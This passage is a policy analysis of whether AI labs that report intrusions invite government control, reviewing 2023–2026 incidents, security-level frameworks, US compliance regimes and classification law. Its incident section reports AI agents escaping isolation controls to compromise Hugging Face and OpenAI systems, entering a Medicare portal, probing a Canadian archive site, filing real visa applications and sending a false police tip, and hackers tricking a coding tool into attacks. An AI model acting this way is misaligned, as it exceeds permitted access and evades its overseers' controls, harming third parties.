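The other three cases, which involve no intrusion into a lab, are relevant mainly because they show how officials react when an AI company brings them bad news.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tricked its coding tool into attacking about thirty organizations around the world and succeeded against a few. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts, warned the targets and coordinated with the authorities. The hackers were Anthropic's customers and, as far as anyone has reported, never got inside its systems. In response, Congress asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to testify.

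Anthropic has continued to publish such findings. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) describes the company's September 2026 report, which said that Iran had used its models to track US Navy ships and that a Chinese-linked operation had used the models to track Uyghurs and try to recruit them as spies. Presumably the company did not regret its first report, but misuse reports are the easiest kind to make. They show that a lab is vigilant, whereas reporting stolen weights means admitting that its security failed.

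In the summer of 2026, there were incidents in which a lab's own agents were the intruders, the largest being the July attack on Hugging Face. In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. State, local and federal officials, including the White House, scrutinized the company afterwards. OpenAI now says that governments should require AI developers to secure the systems they control, so it is publicly asking for at least one form of government control that people with this fear see as a threat.

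A smaller incident, which OpenAI was late in reporting to Australia, did more damage to the company's relations with a government. In June, one of its agents entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a hearing followed in October. The government plans to consider a rule that would require companies to report such incidents but would not regulate how they guard their systems or who may work on them.

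In Canada, the first report to the government came from an outside research lab, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems. Transluce found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June, and it told the government on September 28, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce could not confidently link the agents to OpenAI but said the behavior matched activity it had recently attributed to the company. OpenAI then had to review Transluce's findings and answer officials' questions about them, which put it in a weaker position than if it had reported the attempts itself.

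Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real one. Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents the next day. The department said that it had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised.

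By that Friday, the Super Intelligence Force had declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models as a national security obligation, rather than a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Clayton later said that the task force had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations patch their systems.

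In another incident from Anthropic's report, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, and the site marked it as spam. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, and that the police criticized a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A lab that takes months to notice an incident may look as though it hid it, and so might a lab that finds a spy a year late.

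### Washington's response, and what was already under way

The burst of federal activity that autumn is easy to misread as a reaction to these reports. Some of it began earlier.

Six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord with President Trump on September 29, the day before OpenAI found the recorder. According to iDNES.cz (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors and appoint an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

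Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, before the public knew about either the visa applications or the recorder. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) connects the announcement to his meeting with company leaders the week before. But OpenAI discovered the recorder on September 30 and contacted the FBI afterwards, so some officials may already have known about it when Trump created the task force, and a confidential report could have influenced his decision. The simpler explanation is that the task force grew out of the accord and a summer of runaway agents, and nothing public contradicts it.

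The October 9 demand is the clearest case of a disclosure leading to an official act, since it came within about a day of the disclosure and mentioned the same kind of incident. The task force called reporting an obligation that day, but on October 17 Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk (2026). A company that ignored the demand would have risked the government's anger, but it's hard to say which law it would have broken.

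At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Protecting labs from spies is not listed as a separate area. At the meeting, Emil Michael of the Pentagon also formally took charge of designing the reporting system for labs.

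In June, Michael was already saying that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. The October incidents gave him a mandate to act on that view. A state intrusion would probably work the same way, because officials who want a rule tend to have it ready before an incident gives them permission to act.

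The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, and they ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen controls before systems resume operation. Espionage would not fit this category, because the AI system or its data would be the target. Hoefer points out that the category excludes even attacks in which an adversary feeds hidden instructions to a model. Once it exists, Michael's process will be more useful to a lab that discovers a spy, because it covers breaches.

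On espionage, officials have mostly issued warnings. The day after the task force's first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that companies and the government both "need to be wary", and named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technically capable rivals. He announced no new requirements for how labs protect their secrets.

The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated October 13, the day it also unsealed the complaint against Alfozan, and made the task force public on November 5. Departments rarely draft such a document in two weeks, and the new body absorbs an AI task force that the department had announced in January, so it may not have been a response to the case, despite the shared date. According to the National Law Review (2026), its functions include organizing the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, recommending enforcement priorities and acting as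 the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force. Its targets include foreign state actors who misuse AI and companies engaged in unlawful conduct.

That memorandum could worry a lab. The law review article advises companies that use AI to prepare for subpoenas about their technology and safeguards, which would be a mild form of compelled access. But the department also instructed the task force to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Since prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open or settle an AI case, the article predicts that investigations will slow down and that company lawyers will gain another office where they can argue their side.

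The recorder case drew a stronger reaction outside government. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, called the industry's lack of federal safeguards a national security threat and raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies, Mint reports. Vetting staff by nationality would affect far more people than it would catch. Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident with a naturalization interview scheduled for November 6, and he had worked at Meta for five years before joining OpenAI. By early December, the case had not led to any federal rule on the nationality of lab staff.

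The labs have tightened their own vetting instead. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff, and Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter. Some of this predates the recorder. OpenAI appointed a former FBI official to run corporate security in August 2025, and Anthropic set up its national security advisory council the same year. A lab that fears government control has a reason to take these measures early, because each one weakens the argument that only the state can guard the technology. The hires also bring in people who know whom to call in Washington, which should make reporting more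 likely.

Meanwhile, the government's ability to run anything like a takeover has not visibly grown. Commerce's AI center, CAISI, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which critics worry will politicize the center's findings. The change also gives the civilian agency that labs would rather deal with a more direct channel to the president.

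On December 3, members of the task force met the accord's six signatories and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. These milestones, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concern what models might do to the outside world, and none sets a standard for keeping foreign spies out. In November the task force had urged regulators to go easy on companies overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks, and two months after the industry's most public spying scare, the government was still asking labs to supervise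 themselves.

### The missing case

No public case as of early December 2026 matches the one the fear assumes, in which a foreign state is shown to have stolen secrets from a frontier lab and the lab then tells its government. The closest cases each lack at least one of these features. Ding's theft had a foreign beneficiary, but no one abroad has been proven to have directed it. Gladstone AI described an attack on an American data center, but the victim has not been named. In July 2026 researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. In October another security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's systems and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. In its account of what Cathedral accessed, Anthropic mentions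 only business contact information and basic user records.

If small private firms can get this far, it would be surprising if no intelligence service had. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that people using false identities have sought jobs there and that it expects more to try. No theft has been confirmed, which could mean that labs have been lucky, that they haven't noticed, or that they and the government have kept it secret. The public evidence can't show which explanation is right, and each has very different implications for the fear that reporting intrusions will bring government control.

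That also limits what can be concluded from the six cases, none of which led to control. Even if all six had been the same kind of event, with the same independent chance of leading to control, they would rule out very little. The 10% chance of control after a report in the earlier example would produce six cases without control about 53% of the time, and a 39% chance would still do so one time in twenty. Only two of the six, Ding's theft and the recorder, involve a company telling the American government that someone had stolen, or tried to steal, its secrets. With two cases, even a 78% chance of control would produce none one time in twenty.

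The sample would also miss a lab that reported a break-in quietly and got help, or one that received a secret order. Three of the six disclosures (Anthropic's two and OpenAI's report of the recorder) reached officials of the current administration, which prefers voluntary arrangements and is still waiting for its task force's recommendations. Another president, or the same one after a confirmed Chinese theft of a leading model, might respond quite differently.

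The cases support the narrower conclusion that officials have reacted quickly when a company brought them bad news about AI, and have made demands of the whole industry more than of that company. So far, they have insisted only on more reporting.

| What happened | Was a state shown to be involved? | Who learned of it, and when | What government did | Which of the four outcomes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
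| A hacker stole staff discussions from OpenAI, early 2023 | No. OpenAI judged the hacker a private individual | Staff in April 2023, the public in July 2024. OpenAI did not tell the FBI | Nothing publicly known against OpenAI | None |
| Linwei Ding took Google's AI trade secrets, 2022–2023 | In part. He was convicted of economic espionage for China's benefit, without proof that officials directed him | Google found out in December 2023 and then told law enforcement | Arrested and convicted Ding | None |
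| Hackers used Anthropic's model for espionage, 2025 | Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state group, which did not break into the lab | Targets and authorities during the investigation, the public in November 2025 | Congress sought testimony from the chief executive | None |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | No | OpenAI learned in August and told Australia in mid-September | Held a hearing in October; plans to consider mandatory reporting | None so far |
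| Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications, May and August 2026 | No | The State Department on October 8, the public on October 9 | Declared within about a day that all AI companies must report and remedy incidents, with no penalty named | None. The demand concerns reporting and repair, with no security standard |
| An employee allegedly hid a recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | No. In November prosecutors knew of no evidence of espionage | The FBI after September 30, the public on October 13 | Arrested the employee on October 9 and charged him with intercepting conversations | None |

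## Mandated security rules

None of the six cases led to a binding security rule for the company involved, so there are only proposals for what such a rule would contain. Anyone drafting one would probably start from the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a nonprofit research organization. The report lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and, according to Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it, estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. From these, it defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker that a lab at each level could probably stop.

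| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort | A criminal who sends fake login pages to thousands of companies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An organized gang, or an employee who copies files before leaving |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking units on routine operations | An intelligence service working through a long list of targets |
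| SL5 | Leading state hacking units on top-priority operations | An intelligence service that wants this lab's model above almost anything else |

Ordinary companies already use the basic measures, such as prompt software updates and two-factor logins. To stop gangs and insiders, a lab has to keep every copy of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of employees who can reach them, and watch for staff who might steal. To stop a determined intelligence service, it needs measures that few commercial companies use, including research networks with no outside connection, hardware that lets a model answer questions without releasing its weights, and a physical cap on how much data can leave. The cap works because weights are huge files and answers to customers are small. If the weights fill a terabyte and a thief can slip out only a gigabyte a day, the theft takes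 a thousand days.

A rule that protected only weights would leave out much of what a foreign state wants. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research secrets and finds 44 ways to steal them. These secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A recorder in a conference room could therefore do serious damage even at a lab whose weights were secure.

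Labs don't publish their level on the SL scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk released by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though labs will probably restrict them to data centers. If a small security firm could reach the repository that held most of OpenAI's code in the July 2026 break-in, the code was probably not protected at SL3, although the weights may have been better guarded.

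The cost of the top levels is also unclear. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centers, and it assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. In a proposal published by the think tank IFP, people who helped define the levels call for a national sprint to reach SL5, which suggests that they don't expect labs to get there on ordinary security budgets. Budgets also leave out the time researchers lose when they can't copy a model to a convenient machine.

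### What makes security rules work

Whether a rule made labs more secure would depend on how well the government ran it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a third RAND report, looked for lessons in existing American compliance regimes, meaning sets of security rules and the systems for checking and enforcing them. They count seven, although their overview lists eight, which cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear plants, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, contractors with classified information, and contractors with other sensitive defense information.

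In early 2025, the researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time. There is little public data on how secure the companies under each regime are. The study can therefore show what helped or hindered compliance, but not which regime best keeps intruders out.

It concludes that a regime needs four things: an overseer with enough legal power and staff, clear requirements, independent checks, and consequences for companies that fall short. The electric grid's industry body lacked legal power for decades. It ran voluntary standards that some utilities didn't fully follow, and in 2005 Congress gave it the authority to penalize them. In health care, the overseer had too few staff. The rules on patient records cover more than a million organizations, yet the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010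 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches rose sharply.

Independent checks made a large difference. The Pentagon at first let defense contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found companies without two-step logins and with poor protection for sensitive documents. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment. Health regulators also found widespread violations when they began proactive audits. Outside checks can fail too, since some of the scanners that certify payment-card security missed known weaknesses.

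Detailed rules are easier to understand and enforce, but they can turn security into box-ticking. Rules that set a goal and let each company choose its methods adapt better, but they need skilled inspectors, and small companies struggle with the paperwork. Rules can also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer applied to them. The chemical security program's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

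Mitch and colleagues set out four possible regimes for AI and say the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think the technology is.

| Option | Who would have to comply | Security gained | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a federal regulator | Every developer of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
| Condition for selling AI to federal agencies | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
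| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody | Low | Light |

The federal law would sort labs by the computing power they use in training, with the strictest duties above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the state laws use. Labs in that tier would write a security plan aimed at stopping foreign states, and government hackers would test their defenses. All covered labs would have 72 hours to report a significant incident. Even this option aims mostly at SL3 and SL4, so it would not cover a rival state's top-priority operation.

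A lab that broke the rules would first get time to fix the problem, typically 30 to 90 days. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million a day, up to around 2% of annual revenue. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would reach that limit, $400 million, after 78 days. Labs would be more afraid of the regulator halting their training until they had fixed the problem.

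Procurement rules may be the more likely response to a sudden scandal because they need no new law. The White House budget office could issue a policy memo, and procurement officials could then write the security requirements into federal contracts. The requirements would apply only to labs that sell to the government.

### Colonial Pipeline: a mandate that lasted

In May 2021 criminals attacked the business systems of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and the company stopped delivering fuel to much of the US East Coast for six days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipelines as well as airports, had relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidance for two decades, according to JD Supra, and was criticized for it after the attack. Within weeks, the TSA began imposing mandatory rules.

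TSA issued its first binding directive on May 27, as DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) records. The directive required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a security coordinator reachable at any hour, and compare their defenses with TSA's guidance. A July 19 directive added specific protective measures, a recovery plan and a yearly review by an outside party. TSA used an emergency power that let it skip the usual public comment period. Such directives lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies them, which the board has done repeatedly.

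Pipeline operators objected to the speed and detail of TSA's rules. DWT's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022) reports that they had only 30 days for the first assessment, and that TSA kept the July directive secret, which hindered outside scrutiny and cooperation within the industry. By mid-2022 operators had sent TSA more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022). SecurityWeek cites a Politico report that the requests overwhelmed the agency's cybersecurity team.

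TSA loosened its requirements but kept them mandatory. In May 2022 it extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24, and that July it replaced many of the detailed instructions with security goals that each operator could meet in its own way, subject to TSA's approval of its plan. It has renewed the directives under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

TSA's January 2026 notice, *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*, estimates that about 100 respondents spend 80,231 hours a year on security plans and related documents. That is roughly 800 hours each, or two-fifths of one full-time job. Reporting incidents takes far less, about seven hours per operator based on figures in PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Security Paperwork Gets Another Routine TSA Extension*. A large company would hardly notice this paperwork, though the estimates leave out the much larger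 cost of changing equipment. In August 2025, TSA asked for comments on its estimate and received none.

The Colonial attack also helped to produce a much slower mandate. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) lists it, along with the SolarWinds hack of government and corporate networks, among the reasons for the 2022 federal reporting law. More than four years after that law passed, in November 2026, the rule under it was still waiting for White House approval. The government had used an existing emergency power to issue binding rules less than a month after the attack.

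But the pipeline mandate doesn't support the fear about reporting, because drivers on the East Coast could see that fuel had stopped, and TSA would have acted even if Colonial had told the government nothing.

### Salt Typhoon: a mandate that lasted ten months

The Chinese state hacking group Salt Typhoon gave regulators a case much more like a theft from an AI lab, because the hackers spied without interrupting customers' phone service. The group got into at least eight American communications companies. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) says that it gained access to the systems carriers use to handle the government's lawful wiretap requests.

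On January 16, 2025, about three months after the press reported the campaign, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reinterpreted the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. The 1994 law requires phone companies to make wiretaps possible, and the FCC concluded that it also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The ruling took effect immediately, and a carrier that failed to patch known weaknesses would seem to be breaking the law, according to TLP's *The FCC Releases a Declaratory Ruling and NPRM* (2025). The FCC also proposed that broadband, cable, satellite and wireless companies write security plans and certify that they had carried them out.

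The FCC issued the ruling in the last days of its Democratic majority, over the dissent of Republican commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington (National Law Review, *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling*, 2025). Carr then became chairman, and on November 20, 2025 the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules.

The majority said that the ruling had misread the 1994 law, and that the earlier commission had settled important questions without asking for public comment. It called the approach vague and ineffective against an attack like Salt Typhoon. According to GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*, the carriers had by then agreed to patch faster, tighten access, hunt for intruders and share more information. The majority preferred to build on that cooperation, and pointed to narrower rules it had adopted, such as one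 requiring owners of undersea cables to write security plans. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with two other industry trade groups, also criticized the ruling, calling it "prescriptive and counterproductive".

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, describing the intrusions as a wake-up call that had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses (Gomez, 2025). She also argued that the commission was giving up its only enforceable effort to address them. The FCC may have lacked the power it claimed, but Gomez may still be right that carriers had too little reason to spend money on security without it.

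Several differences could explain why the pipeline rules survived and the FCC's didn't. The Colonial Pipeline attack caused fuel shortages that voters noticed, and TSA had an explicit emergency power and softened its rules when operators complained. The FCC stretched an old law, acted days before a change of administration, and was responding to Salt Typhoon, an intrusion few customers could notice. A quiet theft of model weights would be more like Salt Typhoon on all these points except perhaps the timing. No federal agency has an emergency power over AI labs as clear as TSA's over pipelines, so a president who wanted a mandate quickly would probably have to rely on contracts or stretch another law.

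Both episodes led to a rule, at least for a while, but they were chosen as precedents because regulators reacted. They therefore aren't evidence of how often intrusions produce mandates, since intrusions that led to no rule rarely attract this kind of study. They do suggest that mandates, when they come, cover the whole industry. TSA regulated about a hundred operators because of one company's breach, and the FCC's ruling also applied to carriers that the hackers had never entered.

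### Defense contractors

Defense contractors have worked for years under the arrangement that some labs fear. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts requires companies that handle sensitive defense information to meet cybersecurity standards and report intrusions. Companies that do classified work follow more detailed rules and need a government clearance for their premises. An employee who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison. The contractors are still private firms with their own shareholders and customers besides the government.

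The Pentagon has power over its contractors because it buys from them. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose its clearance or its contract, and one that finds them too burdensome can stop bidding. According to Mitch and colleagues, many small firms don't bid because they can't afford the security staff. In return for following the rules, contractors get help that ordinary companies don't, including free security testing by government experts.

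The comparison between defense contractors and AI labs has limits. The Pentagon can stop working with a contractor, but a lab that earns most of its money from the public could give up Pentagon contracts. The contractor rules and the reporting duty that comes with them may not cover a lab's commercial models. Contractors also report because they agreed to in advance, whereas a lab that reports a theft voluntarily doesn't know what officials will ask for next, which a contract would specify.

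### Rules for labs, in force and proposed

For now, the binding rules mostly let each lab set its own security standard. The state laws require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but they don't specify a security level. A lab could therefore comply by promising only SL2 and meeting it.

Federal contracts are moving toward more specific security requirements. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to set physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys and write them into its contracts. The government also planned to finalize two procurement rules in September 2026, one setting common cybersecurity standards for unclassified federal systems and the other covering incident reports from contractors, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*. Officials had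 proposed both in 2023, and cybersecurity rules that don't follow an emergency have normally moved slowly.

The proposals in Congress closest to a security mandate are modest. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in 2025, would have the NSA write an optional playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. Some people think labs should secure their model weights against theft before they train stronger models, but this hasn't become law.

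California's November 2026 recommendations go further. Besides wider incident reporting and shutdown powers, they propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that independent testers check each stage of training and release, according to Random Lengths News. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations focus on what a model might do and include little about who might steal it, but the auditors could help with both. Governor Newsom has told agencies to speed up two new laws, which create a framework for independent verification organizations and a public registry of AI auditors. A lack of independent checks has undermined many older regimes, so a state that already had qualified auditors could add a rule against theft fairly easily.

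### How heavy the burden would be

A rule requiring SL3 security would probably add little to what a leading lab should already be spending. Criminal gangs and dishonest employees threaten any company with valuable secrets, and a shared rule would keep careful labs from losing ground to careless ones. But a rule adopted in response to a state intrusion would target the wrong attacker, because SL3 isn't meant to stop an intelligence service.

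Higher security levels are harder to judge, partly because the lab bears only some of the loss from a theft. It keeps its own copy of the weights, while the rest of the country faces a stronger rival or attacks that use the stolen model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs a lab $300 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of losing its weights by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $3 billion, the rule saves it an average of $150 million a year, half of what the rule costs. If the theft would cost everyone else another $7 billion, the total average saving is $500 million a year, and the rule is worth having even though the lab wouldn't choose it. This result depends heavily on how much the rule reduces the risk. If the reduction were only two points, the total saving would be $200 million a year, less than the rule costs.

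A rule that demanded SL5 would come much closer to the control that labs fear than anything TSA asked of the pipeline companies. If no lab could meet it, the rule would in effect be an order to stop training, and the labs would depend on the government for time, help and exemptions. A lab might have to let the NSA test its networks and let officials vet its staff, which could exclude some of its foreign researchers. Rules this strict would start to give officials a say over who works at a lab and how fast it moves.

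## Classification and limits on publishing research

Classification would take away a lab's freedom to publish what it likes, which even the strictest security rule would leave in place. But no American law gives officials a general power to declare a private company's research secret. They have to use one of several narrower laws, and most of a frontier lab's work fits those laws badly.

### The ordinary classification system

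The labels "secret" and "top secret" are based on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision, the information must fall into a listed category, and its disclosure must be reasonably likely to damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced.

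A new training method could easily pass the other three tests but fail the one on ownership and control, because the lab paid for the work, did it for its own purposes and keeps the results on its own machines. "Control" is also narrow, since the order defines it as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* notes that officials are also supposed to leave information unclassified when they have "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy.

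Under an earlier order, which President Reagan signed in 1982, officials could classify private research only if the government acquired a proprietary interest in it or if it drew on classified information that the researcher had already received. Obama's order drops that provision, but its ownership test has much the same effect. Both conditions matter to a lab that reports an intrusion, because accepting government help can trigger either one.

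### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 does reach private work. Its authority extends to inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. The process has several steps:

1. The Patent and Trademark Office screens every new application for subject matter that may affect national security, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.
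2. It shows the sensitive applications to defense agencies, which judge whether disclosure would be "detrimental to national security".
3. If an agency objects, the office issues a secrecy order. It withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention.
4. The order lasts a year. The agency can renew it for a further year at a time, as often as it thinks the national interest requires.
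5. The inventor can petition the office for permission to disclose, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

An inventor who talks anyway risks losing the patent rights and up to two years in prison.

The patent office had 5,784 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The number later reached 6,543, according to the patent-law video *Your patent sucks*. Most cover inventions that the government helped pay for. Private inventors with no government connection received 39 new "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2017 and 18 in fiscal 2025. The agencies have not released their criteria, so nobody outside government knows exactly what leads to an order, the Federation of American Scientists notes.

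The act offers compensation, but it is hard to collect. Once an invention would have qualified for a patent if not for the secrecy order, its owner can ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage and for any use the government has made of the invention. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of the sum it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. For example, if the agency values the loss at $4 million and the owner values it at $20 million, the owner gets at most $3 million without a settlement. To get more, the owner has to prove the invention's market value in court, even though nobody was allowed to sell it.

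The act takes effect only when somebody applies for a patent, so it does not cover a training method that a frontier lab keeps as a trade secret.

### What happened in cryptography

The government has tried to use these powers on a young field of computer science before. In the mid-1970s academics began publishing strong methods of encryption, a subject previously confined largely to the NSA. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main American society of electrical engineers that its cryptography conferences might break arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously, so Professor Martin Hellman presented papers on behalf of two of his graduate students at a conference that October.

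In the spring of 1978 the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to two sets of inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and his partners, private inventors in Seattle, had designed a voice scrambler. Davida's university protested, newspapers covered both cases, and the government lifted both orders before the end of the year.

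The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued that the agency needed some legal control over public research. In 1981, a committee of academics and NSA representatives recommended a milder system, in which researchers would send drafts to the NSA and could refuse any changes it asked for. Davida sat on the committee and dissented. Many researchers cooperated, and the field kept publishing.

In the 1990s, the State Department, which then treated encryption software as a munition, told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a license to publish an encryption program. He sued, and a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of appeals judges agreed by two to one in 1999. The full court set the panel's opinion aside to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, a federal appeals court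 in Ohio also held that source code is protected speech, but left the government room to justify restrictions on national security grounds.

This legal protection is weaker than people sometimes claim. The Ohio ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where most of the leading labs are. A research paper on a new training method has at least as strong a claim to protection as Bernstein's program, but a file of model weights has a weaker one because it is a long list of numbers that nobody reads to learn anything.

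The NSA also had less leverage over cryptographers than it would have over AI labs. A cryptographer could do important work with a pencil and a modest computer, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. They do so in huge data centers, and several of them sell to the government.

### "Born secret" and the hydrogen bomb article

Nuclear weapons are the only subject on which a private person's own ideas can be secret from the moment they exist. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, restricts all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. People call this information "born secret" because it is restricted even if the government doesn't own it or mark it as classified. It stays secret until officials declassify it.

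AI research doesn't fit that definition, however dangerous the model, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Drafting one would be difficult because companies and universities developed modern AI largely in public, and the same methods improve both chatbots and weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow subject, and the government developed them in secret. Existing law could still apply to an AI lab, though. If its model worked out how to build a nuclear warhead, that answer would be restricted data even if no government scientist had worked on it.

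The government tested the law against a publisher only once, and the case went badly for it. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. He pieced the design together from published sources, factory visits and interviews, partly to show that it was not really secret. A draft reached the Department of Energy, which concluded that it contained restricted data and offered to rewrite the sensitive parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

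Judge Robert Warren barred publication that March. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical and no statute had authorized banning them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could never be undone.

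A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a report with similar technical detail on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described much of the design in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

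Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional. By suing, the government kept the article out of print for six months, but it also revealed to foreign weapons designers that Morland had got the main idea right.

### Export controls

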